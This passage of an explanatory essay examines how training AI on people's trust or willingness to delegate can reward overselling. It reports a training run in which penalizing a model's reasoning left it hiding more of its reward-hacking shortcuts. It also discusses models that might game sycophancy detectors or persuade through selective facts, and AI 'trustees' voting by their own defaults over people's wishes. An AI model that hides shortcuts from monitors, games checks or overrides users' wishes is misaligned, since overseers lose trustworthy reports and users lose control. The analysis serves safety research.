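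A second experiment, with 964 people, confirmed that training the system for accuracy led to more right answers than always giving a recommendation and an explanation. The system trained for learning taught people more than the one trained for accuracy, but only in the first experiment and only among those who enjoyed effortful thinking less. Buçinca and colleagues partly blame this limited success on a weak training signal and the lack of any form of help that reliably teaches. Each participant answered just six questions in the final test, which gave the system little data to learn from.

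A developer who trained the AI on people's trust would have rewarded both effective help and overreliance. In the first experiment, each group reported more trust in the system that worked best for it than in the standard recommendation and explanation. But participants who trusted the AI more also tended to follow it more often when it was wrong.

Laws such as the EU's AI Act require human oversight of high-stakes systems. In an account of the research from Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, Buçinca says that adding a person under such laws doesn't by itself catch an AI's errors, so how the two work together needs deliberate design.

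These participants made the final decisions themselves, so the experiments concern adoption rather than delegation. The same approach could apply to delegation if a system learned when to offer to take over a decision and when to hand it back, and was rewarded according to the result. This would still require many decisions with known answers and some way to recognize when the AI is likely to be wrong.

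### How a penalty can hide a fault

A developer might penalize visible signs of overselling, such as flattery or promises of success, instead of rewarding good results, but penalties of this kind can go wrong. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalized the model for taking shortcuts, which are ways of earning the reward without doing the task properly, and mistakenly applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning. The model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

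According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%. If the shortcuts themselves increased by that much, for every 100 at the start of the run there were 126 at the end. The number mentioned in the model's reasoning would have fallen from 89 to 80 while the number not mentioned rose from 11 to 46, so anyone who judged the run by that reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking.

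In a comparable run where the penalty didn't depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is decent evidence that penalizing the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning them. The run was small and didn't contribute to any product, and Google uses it to explain why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

If a developer penalized phrases like "you can safely leave this to me", the AI might stop using them and instead persuade people with a careful selection of true facts. Similarly, it might exploit gaps in the sycophancy detector that Shapira and colleagues' penalty needs. A penalty for bad results is harder to evade, because the AI can't improve someone's pension by changing how it persuades them to delegate.

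### Keeping willingness out of training

Google's experience also supports measuring willingness to delegate but never training on it. The developer would train the AI on results and occasionally ask people whether they would hand decisions to it. If their willingness rose while the appropriate-reliance score stayed flat, the developer would have reason to suspect that the AI had become more persuasive without becoming more useful.

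Some researchers worry that a developer who keeps discarding AIs that fail a check is still optimizing for the check, only more slowly. How much this matters depends on how the developer produces the next AI. Suppose half of a developer's training methods produce honest AIs and half produce AIs that oversell themselves, and 90% of the honest AIs pass a check while 30% of the others do. An AI that passes has a 75% chance of being honest. If the developer discards each failure and tries a fresh method, the first AI to pass still has a 75% chance, however many attempts it took. But if the developer trains on the check until the overselling AIs pass as often as the honest ones, an AI that passes has only a 50% chance of being honest.

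Real developers fall somewhere between these cases. They make changes that seem likely to help the next AI pass, rather than picking methods at random. Over many rounds this starts to resemble training, though each check gives the AI far less to adapt to than thousands of training examples would. Keeping the measurement separate therefore slows the damage but doesn't rule it out.

The measures used to test a model must also be separate in practice from those used to train it. They weren't when OpenAI relied on thumbs-up ratings to both train and test the sycophantic GPT-4o update. A product team whose promotions depend on more people delegating may also undo this separation without changing the training code, because it will favour whichever model people delegate to most.

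### When results come late or never

Most of these corrections depend on results. For a pension, a developer can check a few things immediately, such as what the fund charges, whether it suits the woman's retirement date, and whether the AI disclosed its developer's stake in the provider. These checks help, but an AI could pass them all and still choose badly. For other decisions, such as how much risk a society should accept from a new technology, people may never agree on whether the choice was right.

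Joshua Clymer, a safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the leading plans for making AI safe, debated a version of this problem online. Clymer had proposed that people could eventually hand AI safety research to AIs they had good reason to trust. Yudkowsky asked how people who can't tell good safety arguments from bad ones could train an AI to give them good ones.

He imagined a foundation that expects human-level AI in about 2050 and wants an AI that would tell it if this forecast rested on nothing but conformity. The foundation holds essay contests to find its own mistakes, but the judges always give the prize to somebody who says that the danger is even smaller than the foundation thinks. An AI trained on the judges' choices would learn to reassure them. Yudkowsky accepted that training can turn an ability to check solutions into an ability to produce them.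 His point was that when the checking is faulty, training finds the faults. (Others objected that he had misdescribed the real forecast behind his example, which covered a wide range of dates, but the argument doesn't depend on it.)

Clymer agreed that training an AI to say what people want to hear wouldn't work. He expected AIs to gain most of their ability from tasks with checkable answers, then get some training on work that is hard to check. In that stage, the developer would pay particular attention to how the AI changes its mind. Clymer thought an AI that responds to new evidence as sensibly as the most reasonable people do, and isn't merely pretending to be trustworthy, should eventually reach conclusions about as good as people would reach if they had the time.

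One critic asked why good behaviour on easily checked tasks should carry over to tasks nobody can check. Another pointed out that an AI could fail without having faked its good behaviour. A kind musician who suddenly had to run the economy might do it badly, and this wouldn't show that the kindness had been fake. Similarly, an AI that books flights honestly and well may be a poor judge of pensions.

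Clymer's proposal helps if people are better at judging how an AI reasons than at judging what it concludes. That is sometimes true, but the judges in Yudkowsky's example might well also find reasoning more sensible when it is reassuring. A developer could test judges on old questions whose answers are now known. For example, it could ask an AI to choose funds using only what was known in 2000, have people rate its reasoning, and check whether the ratings predict how the funds did. The test works only if the AI didn't learn the answers in training, which is hard to ensure with models trained on much of the internet.

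Honesty learned on checkable tasks seems to spread to other tasks to some extent. Damani and colleagues' model had a calibration error of 0.03 on familiar questions and 0.21 on unfamiliar ones, where ordinary training left an error of 0.46. Liang and colleagues trained a model only on shopping, and its average score on tests for made-up information rose from 0.44 to 0.50, while training on immediate ratings left it at 0.43. However, all of these tests used questions with known answers, and the critics' doubt is about questions without them.

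Yudkowsky's objection applies directly to willingness to delegate. A person who can't check a decision is in the same position as the foundation's judges. If reassurance makes her more willing to hand the decision over, an AI trained on her answers will learn to reassure her. Training on decisions that people can check at least avoids teaching the AI to do this, though nobody can be sure how it will behave on decisions they can't check.

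### Stated wishes and long-term interests

Even when results are available, somebody has to decide which results are good. If the woman asks for a fund with no ups and downs, the AI could buy one, or it could decide that she will need more growth over 25 years and buy shares. Political theorists draw a similar distinction between a delegate, who votes as the constituents wish, and a trustee, who votes for what seems best for them. (The words can confuse here. Someone who delegates a decision to an AI gives it plenty of room to act as a trustee.)

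In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested both roles by having four language models vote on policies on behalf of 100 invented Americans. As delegates, the models predicted how each person would vote. As trustees, they estimated how well off each person would be under either result, in the short and long term, and voted for the better one.

Giving more weight to the long term moved the votes towards the experts' view on policies where experts largely agree. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. On contested policies, the same change moved votes towards the model's default, the position it took when it wasn't voting for anyone in particular. GPT-4o voted in line with its default 63% of the time as a delegate and 83% as a trustee. Averaged across the models, support for increasing immigration into the United States rose from 59% to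 92%.

Fulay and colleagues see a trade-off between better-informed decisions and bias. But on every policy with an expert consensus, the models' default position matched the experts'. The trustee votes may therefore have moved towards the models' own opinions whether or not experts agreed on the policy. The voters were also fictional, so nobody could check whether the votes served their interests. For a developer, the risk is that an AI rewarded for serving people's long-term good will follow its own idea of that good instead of theirs.

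Developers have published guidelines meant to respect both users' wishes and their interests. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, the model should not foster reliance for its own sake, but reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude can simply supply it. If she has said that she wants to improve her skills, Claude should give her a different kind of help.

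OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, warns against flattery, and its October 2025 revision added guidance on emotional dependence. Under that guidance, ChatGPT should support people's relationships with others and avoid behaviour that could isolate them or make them emotionally reliant on it. This fits a lonely user better than the woman with the pension, who isn't attached to the AI and just wants to be rid of the paperwork. Anthropic's test covers her case more directly, though an AI has to guess what she would endorse on reflection, and she may not know herself. If either company also rewarded its model whenever someone handed over a decision, it would be training the model to encourage reliance, despite its own guidelines on restraint.
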